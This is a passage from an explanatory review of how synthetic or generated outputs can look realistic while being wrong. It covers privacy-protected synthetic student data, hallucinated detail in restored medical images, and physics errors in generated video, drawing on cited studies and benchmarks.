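The private statistics could not have corrected this. For these cohorts, they were the share of zeros, how evenly study time was spread over the parts of the day, and how evenly it was spread over the weeks. Swapping a busy week with a quiet one changes none of them. They also don't measure whether different students were busy in the same weeks. If each student is busy at a different time, the cohort's total study time hardly changes from week to week.

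The models must have got the examination dates from somewhere else. The mid-term fell in week 22 in 2022 and week 23 in the other years, and the synthetic peak moved with it. Inoue and Yasutake could not see the prompt, but the dataset's documentation lists the examination schedule, and the published method includes giving the models a description of the data. In the earlier pilot, the prompt included an instruction to assume no examination periods. It seems that somebody later supplied the true dates, and the models generated plausible but false student behaviour for them.

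### How far to trust the check

The number of groups depends heavily on the threshold for linking students. A common rule is to choose the threshold at which the average number of groups is closest to a quarter of the number of students. Inoue and Yasutake report that they first made the mistake of applying this rule separately to the real and synthetic data. In one year the two thresholds were almost equal, at 0.68 and 0.70, but in another they were 0.36 and 0.68. When they recalculated everything with a shared threshold, the difference between real and synthetic data reversed.

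Adjusting each dataset until it has the same average number of groups makes the real and synthetic data look alike on that measure, whatever the students did. This is a small case of the problem the check was meant to find. For the published results, Inoue and Yasutake used a single threshold of 0.68, which they set using only the synthetic data. They also tried four other thresholds, and every real cohort varied more than every synthetic cohort at each of them.

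A check that every synthetic dataset fails would be useless for telling good generators from bad ones. They therefore ran a control experiment with records from four courses at the Open University in Britain, which had between 376 and 2,049 students. They made synthetic versions in three ways:

- Shuffling each column separately kept every column's values but destroyed all relations between columns.
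- Drawing from a multivariate normal distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions) kept the averages and the covariances, which measure how columns vary together.
- A Gaussian copula kept each column's distribution and also the rank correlations, which show whether students who are high in one column tend to be high in another.

The copula passed, with variation within 3.5% of the real figure in all four courses and an average number of groups within 6%. The normal version got the number of groups wrong by 28% to 143%. This shows that synthetic data can pass, but the copula used the real records without any privacy noise, so the experiment doesn't show that data with ReLEAF's level of protection could do the same.

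Part of the check needs no real data. Inoue and Yasutake made 200 copies of each dataset, shuffling each column among the students within each week, and tested whether the original's group counts stood out from those of the copies. All four real cohorts stood out, but three of the four synthetic ones did not, which suggests that those three contained little information beyond that in each column separately. However, standing out does not prove quality, since the inaccurate normal version in the control experiment stood out even more than the real data.

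The gap in variation is large and appears in all four years, so it is strong evidence about these datasets. But the datasets all come from one subject at one institution, and Inoue and Yasutake don't claim that other synthetic data would show a gap of the same size. They suggest that omissions like this one may help explain the pilot's low confirmation rate, but they haven't tested this.

### Whether users can know what the data preserve

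Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* that the problem is general. Synthetic data look like real data, so people are tempted to run any analysis on them, but usually neither the data holder nor the user knows which properties of the real data the synthetic data preserve. The holder can test some analyses before release, but users may run different ones. If the holder knew exactly which analyses users wanted, it could run them on the real data and share the results, and nobody would need synthetic records.

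Better generators can't remove the problem entirely, because a dataset that could be used to answer too many questions accurately would expose individuals. Anyone who knows a class's total exam score and the total without one student can find that student's score by subtraction. With enough approximate answers, an attacker can reconstruct most of the records in a dataset.

Privacy protection can also introduce errors. *Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference* (Abdel-Azim, Wang and Lin, 2026) gives the example of estimating an average. Standard methods cap extreme values to limit any one person's effect on the result, then add noise. If weekly study time were capped at 300 minutes, a student who studied for 600 would count as 300, and the average would be too low however many students took part.

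Kulynych and colleagues accept synthetic data when the data holder designs it to preserve a short list of statistics, as the US Census Bureau did for population counts in 2020. They also accept it for exploration, provided everyone knows the results may be invalid. ReLEAF more or less meets that condition, since its developers now describe the synthetic stage as generating hypotheses and the real-data stage as validating them.

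They therefore reply that nobody has to trust the synthetic data, because checking against the real data will catch false findings. In the pilot, researchers learned this way that eight of their requests had produced nothing that held up. Validation reveals somewhat more about the students than the synthetic data alone, but Ito and colleagues measured the extra risk and considered it tolerable. The human work is also manageable so far. In a later trial with researchers, the reviewer handled most requests within 30 minutes.

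People still have to look at the results. In a trial with 90 undergraduates, Ito and colleagues approved 190 requests, but the students explicitly checked only 124 of them against the real data. Researchers with a paper to publish have more reason to check than these students, who were beginners on a data science course.

### Questions that nobody asks

Validation tests only the findings researchers submit, so even if they submit every one, it can't reveal patterns missing from the synthetic data. Suppose the real data contain 20 patterns worth knowing about, and the synthetic data reproduce five of them and add nine false ones. A researcher who submits all 14 will learn that five are true, a confirmation rate of 36%. The other 15 real patterns remain undiscovered, and the confirmation rate would be the same if they didn't exist.

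A researcher might notice the synthetic peak in study time around the examination weeks and submit the finding that students work harder before exams. The platform would work as intended, because checking the finding against the real data would refute it. But a researcher who wondered whether groups of students form and dissolve during the term would see almost no change in the synthetic data and would probably drop the idea, even though the real data contain large changes. Inoue and Yasutake write that such a finding "would not fail validation; it would never be submitted".

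Feedback to the language models doesn't solve this either, because it comes from the requests researchers submit. It can improve the next year's data on questions people already ask, but it doesn't fix the omissions that discouraged other questions.

Researchers are still better off with this data than with none. One professor who tried the platform similarly said that some discrepancy is acceptable if researchers gain access to data they could not otherwise use. Researchers can also bring questions from theory or from other schools. Inoue and Yasutake discovered what the synthetic data lacked by sending their code to ReLEAF and getting the real weekly counts back, so researchers can use the platform to answer questions that the synthetic data would not lead them to ask.

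The holder could make this routine by publishing a few summary statistics of the real data, such as average study time in each week, with privacy noise added. Researchers would then see at once that some weeks were unusual. But each extra statistic weakens the privacy protection, so the others would need more noise to keep the same guarantee. Inoue and Yasutake leave open whether a holder could release enough weekly information without making the rest of the data less useful.

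## Image restoration that invents realistic detail

Someone looking at a restored image, like a researcher using synthetic student records, has no original to compare it with. Restoration software estimates an image from a damaged or incomplete version of it. It can sharpen a blurred photograph, remove the grain from a picture taken in the dark, or reconstruct an MRI scan from fewer measurements than usual so that the patient spends less time in the machine. In each case some information is missing. Many different sharp photographs would produce the same blurred one, for example, so the software has to fill the gap with patterns it learned from other images.

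Developers want a restored image to have low distortion and high perceptual quality. Low distortion means that the image is close to the true one. A common measure is the mean squared error, the average squared difference between their pixels. High perceptual quality means that nobody can tell the output from real images, whether or not it resembles the original. Beyond a certain point, developers can make the output more plausible only by making it less correct, and vice versa.

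### The perception-distortion tradeoff

Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, proved that this conflict arises however one measures distortion. Call the true image X, the damaged version Y and the restored image X̂. The average distortion is

E[Δ(X, X̂)]

where Δ is any measure of difference that is zero when two images are identical. Perceptual quality depends on the whole collection of outputs, so Blau and Michaeli define it as the gap

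d(p_X, p_X̂)

between the distribution of real images and the distribution of restored ones. A smaller gap means better quality.

This definition comes from a common test in which people see either a real image or a restored one, with equal chance, and guess which it is. The best possible judge is right with probability ½ + ½ TV, where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of real and restored images. TV is 1 if the distributions never overlap and 0 if they are identical, in which case even the best judge does no better than chance.

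Let P(D) be the smallest gap that any restoration method can achieve with an average distortion of at most D. By the theorem, P(D) never rises as D grows, and its graph is convex for most common measures of the gap. Because of this convexity, a method that is already very accurate must give up a lot of realism for a little more accuracy, and the reverse holds for a method that is already very realistic.

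The smallest achievable gap can't grow as D rises, because raising D only adds permitted methods. The curve is also convex. For each image, a weighted coin toss can choose between the best method at one level of distortion and the best at another. The distortion of this mixture is the weighted average of the two distortions, and its gap is at most the weighted average of the two gaps. The curve therefore can't rise above the straight line between any two of its points.

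So far the curve could still be flat, with the most accurate method also perfectly realistic. Blau and Michaeli show that no distortion measure can guarantee this when the damage destroys information. If only one method minimises the distortion, it may be perfectly realistic for one mix of images, but some tiny change in the mix would make it less so. If several methods tie for the lowest distortion, at least one of them is not perfectly realistic.

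They also compared 16 methods for enlarging photographs fourfold. None combined very low distortion with very high perceptual quality, and among the methods closest to the limit, those that produced more realistic images were less accurate. A method far from the limit can still improve in both respects.

Many developers use a generative adversarial network (GAN) to make restored images look realistic. One network produces images, a second, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones, and the first adjusts its output to fool the second. This automates the process of tuning for plausibility. Blau and Michaeli trained such networks to clean up noisy pictures of handwritten digits. As they gave the discriminator more weight, the results went from blurry but accurate to sharp but inaccurate.

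### What realism costs

Suppose a pixel is either +1 or −1 with equal chance, and the measurement carries no information about it. The guess with the lowest mean squared error is 0, which is always off by 1 and so has an error of 1. But no real pixel is 0, so the guess is recognizably fake. A random guess of +1 or −1 looks perfectly real, but it is right half the time and off by 2 the other half, so its mean squared error is (0 + 4) / 2 = 2, twice the minimum.

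Usually the measurement does carry some information. Suppose the true value follows a standard normal distribution, a bell curve with variance 1, and the measurement Y adds independent noise that also has variance 1. The most accurate estimate is Y / 2, with an error of 0.5. These estimates have a variance of only 0.5, so as a group they are too close to zero to pass for real values. Dividing by √2 instead gives them the right variance of 1, and the error becomes

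1 + 1 − 2/√2 = 2 − √2 ≈ 0.586

Here perfect realism raises the error by only 17%. Repeating the calculation with other amounts of noise shows how much this increase depends on the measurement.

| Variance of the noise | Lowest possible error | Lowest error with perfect realism | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.091 | 0.093 | 2% |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.586 | 17% |
| 100 | 0.990 | 1.801 | 82% |

For squared error, Blau and Michaeli proved that the best perfectly realistic method has at most twice the lowest possible error. Picking at random among the images that could have produced the measurement, with likelier images picked more often, always achieves that factor of two. But this method often has more error than realism requires. In the example with equal noise, its error is 1.0, while Y / √2 is just as realistic and has an error of 0.586.

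Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, worked out the whole curve for squared error and one particular measure of the gap, the Wasserstein-2 distance:

D(P) = D* + (P* − P)²

D* is the lowest possible error, P* is the gap between the most accurate method's output and real images, and P is the gap the developer will accept. Because the last term is squared, closing half of the gap adds a quarter as much error as closing all of it. In the example with equal noise, closing half raises the error from 0.500 to about 0.521. Developers can reach any point on the curve by taking a weighted average of the outputs of the most accurate method and the best perfectly realistic one.

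An average error over all pixels hides what matters to a patient, so a factor of two may be less tolerable than it sounds. Suppose 5% of the brains that fit a scan's measurements have a small lesion in a certain place, and count a lesion as 1 and healthy tissue as 0. The most accurate estimate is 0.05, a smudge too faint to notice, with an error of 0.0475. A method that always shows healthy tissue has an error of 0.05, almost as low. A realistic random guess shows a lesion in 5% of these patients, but 95% of the lesions it shows are false, and its error is 0.095. A method with low distortion can therefore still be unsafe because it can hide real lesions, while a realistic method can invent false ones. Doctors need a better measurement to find out which patients are ill.

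### Uncertainty as a separate cost

Researchers call realistic details that are absent from the true image hallucinations. Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024), in *Looks Too Good To Be True*, proved that the lowest achievable uncertainty of a restoration grows as its perceptual quality improves. Their measure of uncertainty is the entropy power of the error,

N(X̂ − X | Y) = (1 / 2πe) × e^(2h/n)

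where h is the entropy of the error once the damaged image is known, and n is the number of pixels. It measures how unpredictable the error is. For a single normally distributed error it equals the variance, but in general it differs from mean squared error. If a method made every image too bright by the same amount, its squared error would rise but its uncertainty would not, because a fixed error is perfectly predictable.

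Damage to an image leaves some uncertainty about the original, and no restoration method can get below that minimum. A method with perfect perceptual quality has at least twice the minimum uncertainty, but the best such method has at most twice the minimum squared error.

The two results are compatible because Cohen and colleagues also use a stricter definition of perceptual quality. For each damaged image, the restored versions must vary in the same way as the true images that could have produced it. Random picks meet this requirement, but Y / √2 doesn't, since it always gives the same answer for the same measurement. In the example with equal noise, the true value has a variance of 0.5 given the measurement, and the error of a random pick has a variance of 1.0, which is double.

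Cohen and colleagues also compared methods for enlarging photographs and filling in missing areas, and found none with both low uncertainty and high perceptual quality. Their proof is stronger evidence than these experiments. Nobody can yet reliably estimate the entropy of whole images, so they used a simpler upper bound, which differed by only about 3% between methods in the test on missing areas. The measure also doesn't count invented details. Higher uncertainty shows that a method relies more on guesswork, but not whether it has added a tumour or a slightly different texture.

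### Tumours that appear and disappear

A few invented leaves in a holiday photograph do no harm. Generated video can look real and still break physical laws. The clearest danger is in medicine, where a doctor may mistake an invented detail for a sign of disease.

In *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) studied networks that convert one kind of MRI image into another. They used CycleGAN, a type of GAN that can learn from two unmatched collections of images. It also learns to convert each image back, which is meant to stop it from ignoring the original. Half of the brain images in the collection it converted from showed tumours. In the collection it had to imitate, they varied the share of images showing tumours from 0% to 100%, in steps of ten percentage points.

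They then converted 300 new images. The more tumours there were in the collection the network had learned to imitate, the more appeared in the results. When the collection contained only healthy brains, the network removed tumours from images of sick patients, and when it contained only brains with tumours, the network added tumours to images of healthy ones. In both cases, training had rewarded the network for producing images that looked typical of the collection.

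A second kind of GAN, trained on matched pairs, changed the apparent diagnosis less often, though its errors still varied with the training mix. The most consistent network had no discriminator and learned only to bring each pixel close to the true one. It failed mainly when it had to convert an image with a tumour after seeing none in training.

The researchers call their main demonstration a caricature. The brain images were synthetic, and in place of a doctor they used a classifier that was right only 80% of the time. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often a hospital's software would make such mistakes. But it is good evidence that the training mix caused them, because when the researchers varied the mix, the tumours varied with it. They recommended that doctors not use such converted images for diagnosis without tools to verify them.

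### Virtual stains that pathologists accept

Later studies, several of them on virtual staining, asked whether specialists notice invented structures. Laboratories dye thin slices of tissue so that pathologists can see the cells under a microscope. In virtual staining, a neural network takes an image of undyed tissue and predicts how the dyed slice would look, which saves time and leaves the tissue free for other tests.

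Researchers often judge these networks by whether experts can tell virtual stains from chemical ones. In *Label-Free Whole Slide Virtual Multi-Staining Using Dual-Excitation Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Microscopy* (2025), pathologists judged virtual stains to be chemical 18 times, were unsure 11 times and identified them as virtual once. For real chemical stains, the counts were 17, 12 and 1. The immunologists in *HistDiT* (2026) also couldn't reliably tell the two apart, but the researchers left a strict test of diagnostic grading by pathologists for later work. Such results show high perceptual quality by Blau and Michaeli's definition, but an image can have that quality and still show the wrong cells.

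*A robust and scalable framework for hallucination detection in virtual tissue staining* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether pathologists would reject bad virtual stains. The researchers made some images with well-trained networks and others with networks they had stopped training too early. Three board-certified pathologists, who didn't see the real stains, scored the nuclei, the rest of the cell and the surrounding tissue from 1 to 4. The researchers counted an average above 2 as acceptable. The comparison used images on which the pathologists agreed, 127 from kidneys and 99 from lungs.

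The pathologists accepted more than 98% of the images from the good networks. They rejected many images from the poor networks, but accepted others that looked well stained but were wrong. Two kidney images were missing several nuclei. In a lung transplant case, the real stain showed many immune cells, a sign that the patient's body was rejecting the organ. One poor network produced a clean image with many of those cells missing, which could have led a pathologist to conclude that there was no rejection.

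The experts were not careless. Huang and colleagues asked them about the quality of the stain, and nobody can tell from a picture alone that a nucleus is missing. Standard measures such as mean squared error also couldn't separate the good networks' images from the poor ones', even with the real stains available for comparison.

Huang and colleagues' own detector did much better. It converts the virtual stain back into an image of undyed tissue, virtually stains that image again and repeats the cycle, which makes small inconsistencies grow. A classifier trained on images from good and poor networks then decides whether to accept the virtual stain. The detector was right for 99.8% of about 2,100 kidney images and 97.8% of about 2,400 lung images, without using the real stains.

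These figures need some caution because Huang and colleagues labelled each image by the network that made it. The detector therefore learned to recognise poorly trained networks, which is easier than finding one false cell in the output of a good network. The test images of virtual stains also came from only three kidney patients and one lung patient. But the detector did catch a kind of failure it had not been trained on, and it still worked fairly well when the researchers trained it on one organ and tested it on the other.

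Good virtual stains can support sound diagnoses. *Label-Free Evaluation of Lung and Heart Transplant Biopsies* reports that diagnoses from virtual and real stains agreed in roughly 80% to 95% of cases. Pathologists also disagree with one another about transplant rejection, so some of the mismatches are probably unrelated to the staining. Comparing diagnoses is a much better test than asking experts to spot the fake, because diagnoses affect patients.

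### Scans that look better than the original

Researchers have found invented details in several kinds of scan. In *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (2026), a network that sharpened CT images added something that looked like plaque and made fatty tissue look like air. The researchers could tell these were errors because they had the normal-resolution scan. *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* shows false lesions that appeared in a PET scan after a network removed the noise. These examples do not show that the problem is common.

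*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) cites a clinical study of brain MRI that tested a reconstruction method called Deep Resolve Boost. Image quality was as good as in the standard scan, or better, in 95.7% of the accelerated sequences, but 84.8% contained new artefacts. An artefact is any feature that the imaging process creates, so many of these were probably harmless, but some could have been mistaken for disease. In two patients, new marks appeared in the temporal lobes, where other images from the same examinations showed no lesions.

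Radiologists can even rate a reconstruction higher than the scan it is meant to reproduce. In *Accelerating Stroke MRI With Diffusion Probabilistic Models Through Large‐Scale Pre‐Training*, one neuroradiologist compared scans of 80 patients and scored the accelerated reconstructions higher than the standard scans on several measures. A second, who reviewed scans from 21 of the patients, found almost no difference. A reconstruction can score higher without any error, because a network can remove noise that is present in the real scan, but the score doesn't show whether the network removed anything else.

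In *Diffusion Probabilistic Generative Models for Accelerated, in-NICU Permanent Magnet Neonatal MRI* (2025), readers compared reconstructed scans of newborns with the full scans and looked for structures that the model had added or removed. The model rarely removed anything, but it added slight structure in a small percentage of cases. The study did not compare diagnoses, so it's unclear whether those additions would have mattered.

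Tests of diagnostic accuracy are fairly encouraging. *Diagnostic assessment of artificial intelligence reconstruction on accelerated prostate MRI* reports a study with eight expert readers and 120 cases. At threefold acceleration, the images looked better than the full scans. At sixfold acceleration, the readers' detection of significant cancers declined, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). That result can't rule out a real loss, and the researchers suggest that sixfold may be close to the point where accuracy begins to suffer.

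*Super-resolution deep learning reconstruction improves brain MRI quality and detection of metastases* reports that sharpening helped three readers find tumours that had spread to the brain. Their overall detection score rose from 0.797 to 0.842, and each reported fewer false lesions, with the totals falling from 95 to 72, from 166 to 133 and from 71 to 39. The study compared two AI reconstructions, so it doesn't show how either would compare with a conventional scan. Still, it is evidence that sharper images don't always mislead.

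Few studies of brain MRI allow a comparison between fidelity metrics and readers' assessments. In *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction*, Mai, Pham and colleagues (2026) reviewed 263 studies and found only 18 (6.8%) that recorded both on the same data. Only 11.3% of studies of generative methods, which the literature often associates with hallucinations, recorded any assessment by readers. The true figures may be higher, because the reviewers checked only titles, abstracts and index terms for these counts.

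Most of the studies rely on scores averaged over the whole image, such as the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic version of mean squared error. Mai and colleagues calculated that, under their assumptions, erasing a small stroke of 100 cubic millimetres from a reconstruction would change this score by about 0.03 decibels, equivalent to a 0.7% change in mean squared error. A developer tuning a network to that score would therefore have almost no reason to preserve the stroke.

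### Showing the guesswork

Many researchers reply that the real mistake is showing only one image. A network that can produce one realistic reconstruction can usually produce many, and the details that differ between them are uncertain. In the pixel example, about half of the samples would be +1 and half −1, so nobody would mistake one of them for a measurement. If a lesion appeared in three reconstructions out of ten, a doctor could order a full scan.

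Averaging several samples can also recover most of the lost accuracy. If a method samples correctly from the possible images, the average of K independent samples has an error of D* × (1 + 1/K), where D* is the minimum possible error. With equal noise, the error is 1.0 for a single sample and 0.55 for the average of ten, close to the minimum of 0.5. The average will look blurry, but the doctor can view it beside the sharp samples.

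Developers can turn the differences into an uncertainty map, which marks the pixels that vary most. Other methods train a network to predict the map directly. In an example from *QUTCC* (2025), two such methods invented the same kind of feature in an accelerated MRI scan, and both maps marked that area as highly uncertain. A reader who checked either map would have had good reason to doubt the feature, though one example can't show how often this works.

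Another option is to check each sample against the measurements. *Principled Confidence Estimation for Deep Computed Tomography* (2026) describes how to calculate which reconstructions are statistically compatible with the data from a CT scanner. Samples that passed this check were significantly closer to the true image than those that failed. The check can't catch false details that fit the measurements as well as the truth does, which are the hardest hallucinations to detect.

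Samples and maps also depend on what the network has learned. *High Volume Rate 3D Ultrasound Reconstruction with Diffusion Models* (2025) warns that, where the scanner took no measurements, samples vary only within the range the model learned and may leave out possibilities that its training data lacked. A network trained only on healthy brains, like Cohen, Luck and Honari's, might remove a tumour from all twenty samples. The map would then show low uncertainty where the image was wrong. Iagaru and colleagues similarly warn that uncertainty scores can mark hallucinations as high-confidence features.

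They propose measuring the ambiguity without relying on the restoration network. Their algorithm searches a collection of realistic images for ones that could all have produced a given measurement, and estimates how much they can differ. If two very different images fit equally well, any method that returns only one of them risks a large error. They also prove that a method whose answers all fit the measurement but differ too little from one another will inevitably invent small details. This supports showing a wide range of reconstructions. But if the collection contains no rare tumours, the algorithm will underestimate the ambiguity too.

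## Generated video that looks real but breaks physical laws

A typical video generator takes a still image and a sentence of text and produces a few seconds of matching video. For an advertisement, the clip only has to look real. But some developers also want to use generators as simulators, often called world models, for training and testing robots, and in a simulator objects have to move correctly as well as look right.

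Upadhyay, Zhang and colleagues explain in *WorldBench* (2026) that conventional physics simulators can be slow and limited in variety, while a video generator could produce almost any scene on demand, including ones that cameras rarely capture. Jain and Wu write in *RigidBench* (2026) that developers increasingly use generated clips to control robots, create practice examples for them and simulate rare driving situations. Physical errors in these clips matter because a robot that learned to catch at half the Earth's gravity would close its hand too late in the real world.

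Researchers disagree about whether a model can learn physics from video. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) sets out both sides. Optimists say a model can hardly predict the next frame of a falling ball without learning something about gravity. Sceptics reply that a model that never acts on the world will struggle to tell causes from coincidences, and that it can produce realistic video by copying common patterns.

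For a long time the main difficulty was making generated video look real, so researchers used automatic metrics of picture quality. Two common ones are SSIM, which compares the structure of generated and real frames, and the Fréchet Video Distance, which compares the overall statistics of two collections of videos. Neither was designed to check physical accuracy, such as whether a ball rolls at the right speed.

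### Filmed experiments

Motamed and colleagues built a test called Physics-IQ by filming 66 scenes, such as a row of dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle. They filmed each scene twice from three angles, which gave 396 videos of eight seconds each. A model receives the first three seconds of a video, or only the frame at the three-second mark if it can't accept video, and generates the remaining five seconds.

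The camera never moves, so a computer can find motion by marking the pixels that change. Three of the four measures are overlaps: the area where both the real and the generated video show motion, divided by the area where either does. They compare where things move, where and when they move, and where and how much they move. The fourth measure is the mean squared error between pixels. The score is

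⅓ × (a₁/r₁ + a₂/r₂ + a₃/r₃) − (e − e₀)

where the a's are the overlaps between generated and real video, the r's are the overlaps between the two real takes, and e and e₀ are the corresponding pixel errors. A second real take would therefore score 100%. For the generator Runway Gen 3, the overlaps were 0.201, 0.115 and 0.116, compared with 0.678, 0.535 and 0.577 for the real takes. The average ratio is about 0.24, and subtracting the extra pixel error of 0.013 leaves a little over 0.22, close to the published score of 22.8%.

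The best of the eight models, a version of VideoPoet that receives several frames, scored 29.5%. OpenAI's Sora came last with 10.0%, partly because it tends to cut to another shot, which the score penalises. Yet Sora's videos looked the most real. When Motamed and colleagues asked an AI model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to pick the generated video out of each pair, it was right 55.6% of the time for Sora, barely better than chance, and 77.3% of the time for VideoPoet.

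Across eight models, the correlation between realism and physics score was −0.46, which is not statistically significant. Motamed and colleagues concluded that the two are unrelated, but eight models are too few to establish that. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.88 to 0.36, and without Sora the correlation would be about +0.2. Sora does show that the most realistic-looking model can also be the least physically accurate.

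### Later scores

Those models date from 2023 and 2024. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models that start from a single frame. With the original prompts and scoring method, their results ranged from 12.7% (Sora 2) to 35.4% (Wan 2.2, whose code and weights are public). The best single-frame model in the first study scored 22.8%, so the best result has improved, but the gap to real video is still large.

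Rädsch and colleagues also found faults in the test. Of 198 test videos, 69 had unclear prompts and 59 contained motion unrelated to the experiment. After they corrected these faults and revised the scoring, the six models scored 25% to 35%, and Wan 2.2 fell from first place to third.

Sora 2 scored 42.8% in a single run in October 2025 but averaged 12.7% on the same prompts in April 2026. Rädsch and colleagues don't explain the drop, but it suggests that a score for an online product may be out of date within months.

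*Off-Manifold Refinement* (2026) lists a much higher score, 60.34%, for a system that generates four videos and uses a separate world model to choose one. The list mixes systems that receive a moving clip with systems that receive only a still image, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the others.

### A physics score that rewards blur

Higher scores on physics benchmarks don't always reflect better physics. Many video generators start from random noise and remove it in steps, often about 50. *What One Sample Cannot See* (Li and Wang, 2026) found that the generator CogVideoX scored 0.356 on the Physics-IQ benchmark with two steps and 0.301 with 50, even though the two-step videos were blurry and objects in them stopped moving too early.

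Physics-IQ compares each generated video with one recording, although the same experiment can turn out in several ways. Suppose a ball balanced on a ridge is equally likely to roll to −1 or +1. A model that picks a side at random has the probabilities exactly right, but its mean squared error is twice that of a model that always shows a blur at 0. Blau and Michaeli proved that there is a similar tradeoff between realism and accuracy in restored images.

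The measures of overlap favor still video because two motionless frames count as a perfect match. If something will move with probability p, and the best overlap a model can expect when it does is 0.3, showing motion gives an expected score of 0.3p and showing none gives 1 − p. The model maximizes its expected score by showing no motion unless motion is at least 77% likely.

To fix this, Li and Wang generate two videos, take their average distance from the recording and subtract half the distance between them. They also replace squared pixel error with ordinary distance. In the ridge example, the random picker's videos average 1 away from the recording and 1 away from each other, so it gets 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The blur gets 1 − 0 = 1, which is worse. On a score built from this measure, where higher is better, all five models they tested did worse with two steps, and CogVideoX fell from 0.737 to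 0.607.

### Exact paths from a physics engine

Jain and Wu used a physics engine, a program that calculates how solid objects move, to get the exact position of every object in every frame. They rendered 100 realistic test clips of objects falling, bouncing and colliding, and gave eight models the first frame and a short description of each. They then measured trajectory error, the typical distance between an object's generated and true positions divided by the distance the objects really moved. The models' averages ranged from 1.98 to 2.84, so even the best model's typical error was about twice the length of the movement. Single falling objects gave the largest errors, because a mistake early in a fall affects most of the later frames.

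Models with higher SSIM tended to have larger trajectory errors (correlation 0.89). However, an earlier 2026 workshop version of *RigidBench*, which covered seven models and ten tasks, reported almost no correlation (0.002) between trajectory accuracy and perceptual quality.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because both are imprecise. With seven models, a correlation near zero is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.75 to 0.75. Jain and Wu's interval for the later figure runs from 0.43 to 0.99, and much of the correlation comes from two versions of one product, Seedance 2.0, which had the most accurate paths and the lowest SSIM. Among the other six models, the published averages give a correlation of about 0.5. Jain and Wu say their figure describes this set of models, not video models in general.

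Comparisons on the same clips are stronger evidence. The fast version of Seedance followed the true path more closely than each of the six rival models on at least 65% of clips, but had a lower SSIM than each on at least 91%. SSIM covers the whole frame, which is mostly motionless background, so one small object has little effect on the score. Choosing between these models by SSIM would have meant rejecting the one with the most accurate motion.

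### Errors that people notice

People can see many physical errors without any reference video. For *Physion-Eval* (2026), Zhang, Jing and colleagues had five models, including Sora 2 and Veo 3.1 Fast, generate 12,718 videos from the first frames and captions of 2,486 real clips. Two of 90 recruited annotators, all with science or engineering degrees, examined each video, and a senior annotator settled disagreements. They produced 10,990 annotations, each giving the time of an error, its type and an explanation.

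Annotators found at least one physical error in 83.3% of third-person videos and 93.5% of first-person ones, which showed kitchen tasks such as cutting and pouring. Kling 2.5 had the lowest error rate for third-person videos (73.8%), and Wan 2.2 had the lowest for first-person ones (83.5%). Zhang and colleagues picked clips with clear physical interactions, so the rates would probably be lower for ordinary footage. The annotators were also looking for errors, and judging realism is partly subjective.

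Untrained viewers missed many of these errors. Zhang and colleagues showed 16 people real clips and generated clips with clear errors, and asked whether each looked physically realistic. For third-person clips, viewers judged the generated ones realistic only 25 to 37 percentage points less often than the real ones. Viewers did better on first-person clips, where the difference was 48 to 62 points.

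AI judges did even worse. The best of ten achieved differences of 19 points for third-person clips and 10 for first-person clips. A developer who used such a judge to select training videos would keep most of the faulty ones. Gu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *PhyWorldBench* that AI judges became more accurate when the prompt told them the video was AI-generated. The researchers suspect that judges trained mostly on real footage tend to interpret whatever they are shown as plausible.

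Gu and colleagues tested 12 video generators on 1,050 prompts. The best, Pika 2.0, produced the right event with the right physics only 26.2% of the time. The models often failed to show sudden changes. For instance, a glass that fell from a table stayed whole. On a set of prompts that called for abrupt changes, the models got the change right 22.1% of the time, compared with 42.1% for gentler versions of the same prompts. No model showed a stone falling much faster than a feather. In one video, an apple hung in the air and dropped only when the camera moved. Gu and colleagues think some models produce cinematic effects at the expense of physics, perhaps because of their training footage.

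When Upadhyay and colleagues asked 50 people to rate generated videos, the realism ratings had a correlation of 0.77 with how closely the objects' outlines matched the true ones. People's impressions of moving objects seem to be a better guide to accuracy than SSIM.

### A ball rolling behind a box

Suppose a ball rolls at 1 metre per second behind a box half a metre wide. At 24 frames per second, it should reappear after 12 frames. Viewers will probably notice if the ball never comes out, changes colour or passes through the box.

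Now suppose the ball slows to 0.8 metres per second as it goes behind the box and rolls on at that speed. It reappears after 15 frames, an eighth of a second late. Kinetic energy is proportional to the square of speed, so the ball has lost 36% of its kinetic energy, though anyone who noticed might attribute the delay to friction. If the ball came out at 1.2 metres per second, it would have gained 44% with nothing to push it.

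To detect such errors, someone has to track the object and know the scale of the scene. Upadhyay and colleagues put a checkerboard of known size in the background, used software to follow the object, and fitted a curve to its positions:

y = y₀ + v₀t + ½gt²

Here y is the distance fallen after time t, v₀ is the starting speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. On real videos of falling objects, the method gave 9.78 metres per second squared, close to the true 9.81. When models continued simulated drops, the average was 5.8 for Kling 3.0, 1.2 for Wan 2.2 and 10.5 for Nvidia's Cosmos-2.5. An object dropped from one metre takes 0.45 seconds to land on Earth and 0.59 seconds with Kling's gravity, a difference of about three frames. Cosmos's average was good, but its individual estimates had large errors in both directions, with a standard deviation of 3.9. The paths usually had a realistic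 shape, which makes the wrong acceleration harder to see.

Some of these models received only a single frame, which doesn't show how fast an object is already moving. A slow fall could also be a normal fall shown in slow motion. But Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2025), in *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear*, found that two balls in the same generated video often fell at different rates. Slow motion can't explain that, because it would slow both balls equally.

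### Whether newer models and physics training help

Optimists expect these errors to shrink as models improve, just as language models learned grammar by predicting text. Physics-IQ scores have risen since the first study, but progress is uneven. In the simulated drops, gravity averaged 7.5 and 10.8 for the two first-generation Cosmos models, about 4 for both second-generation models, and 10.5 for Cosmos-2.5.

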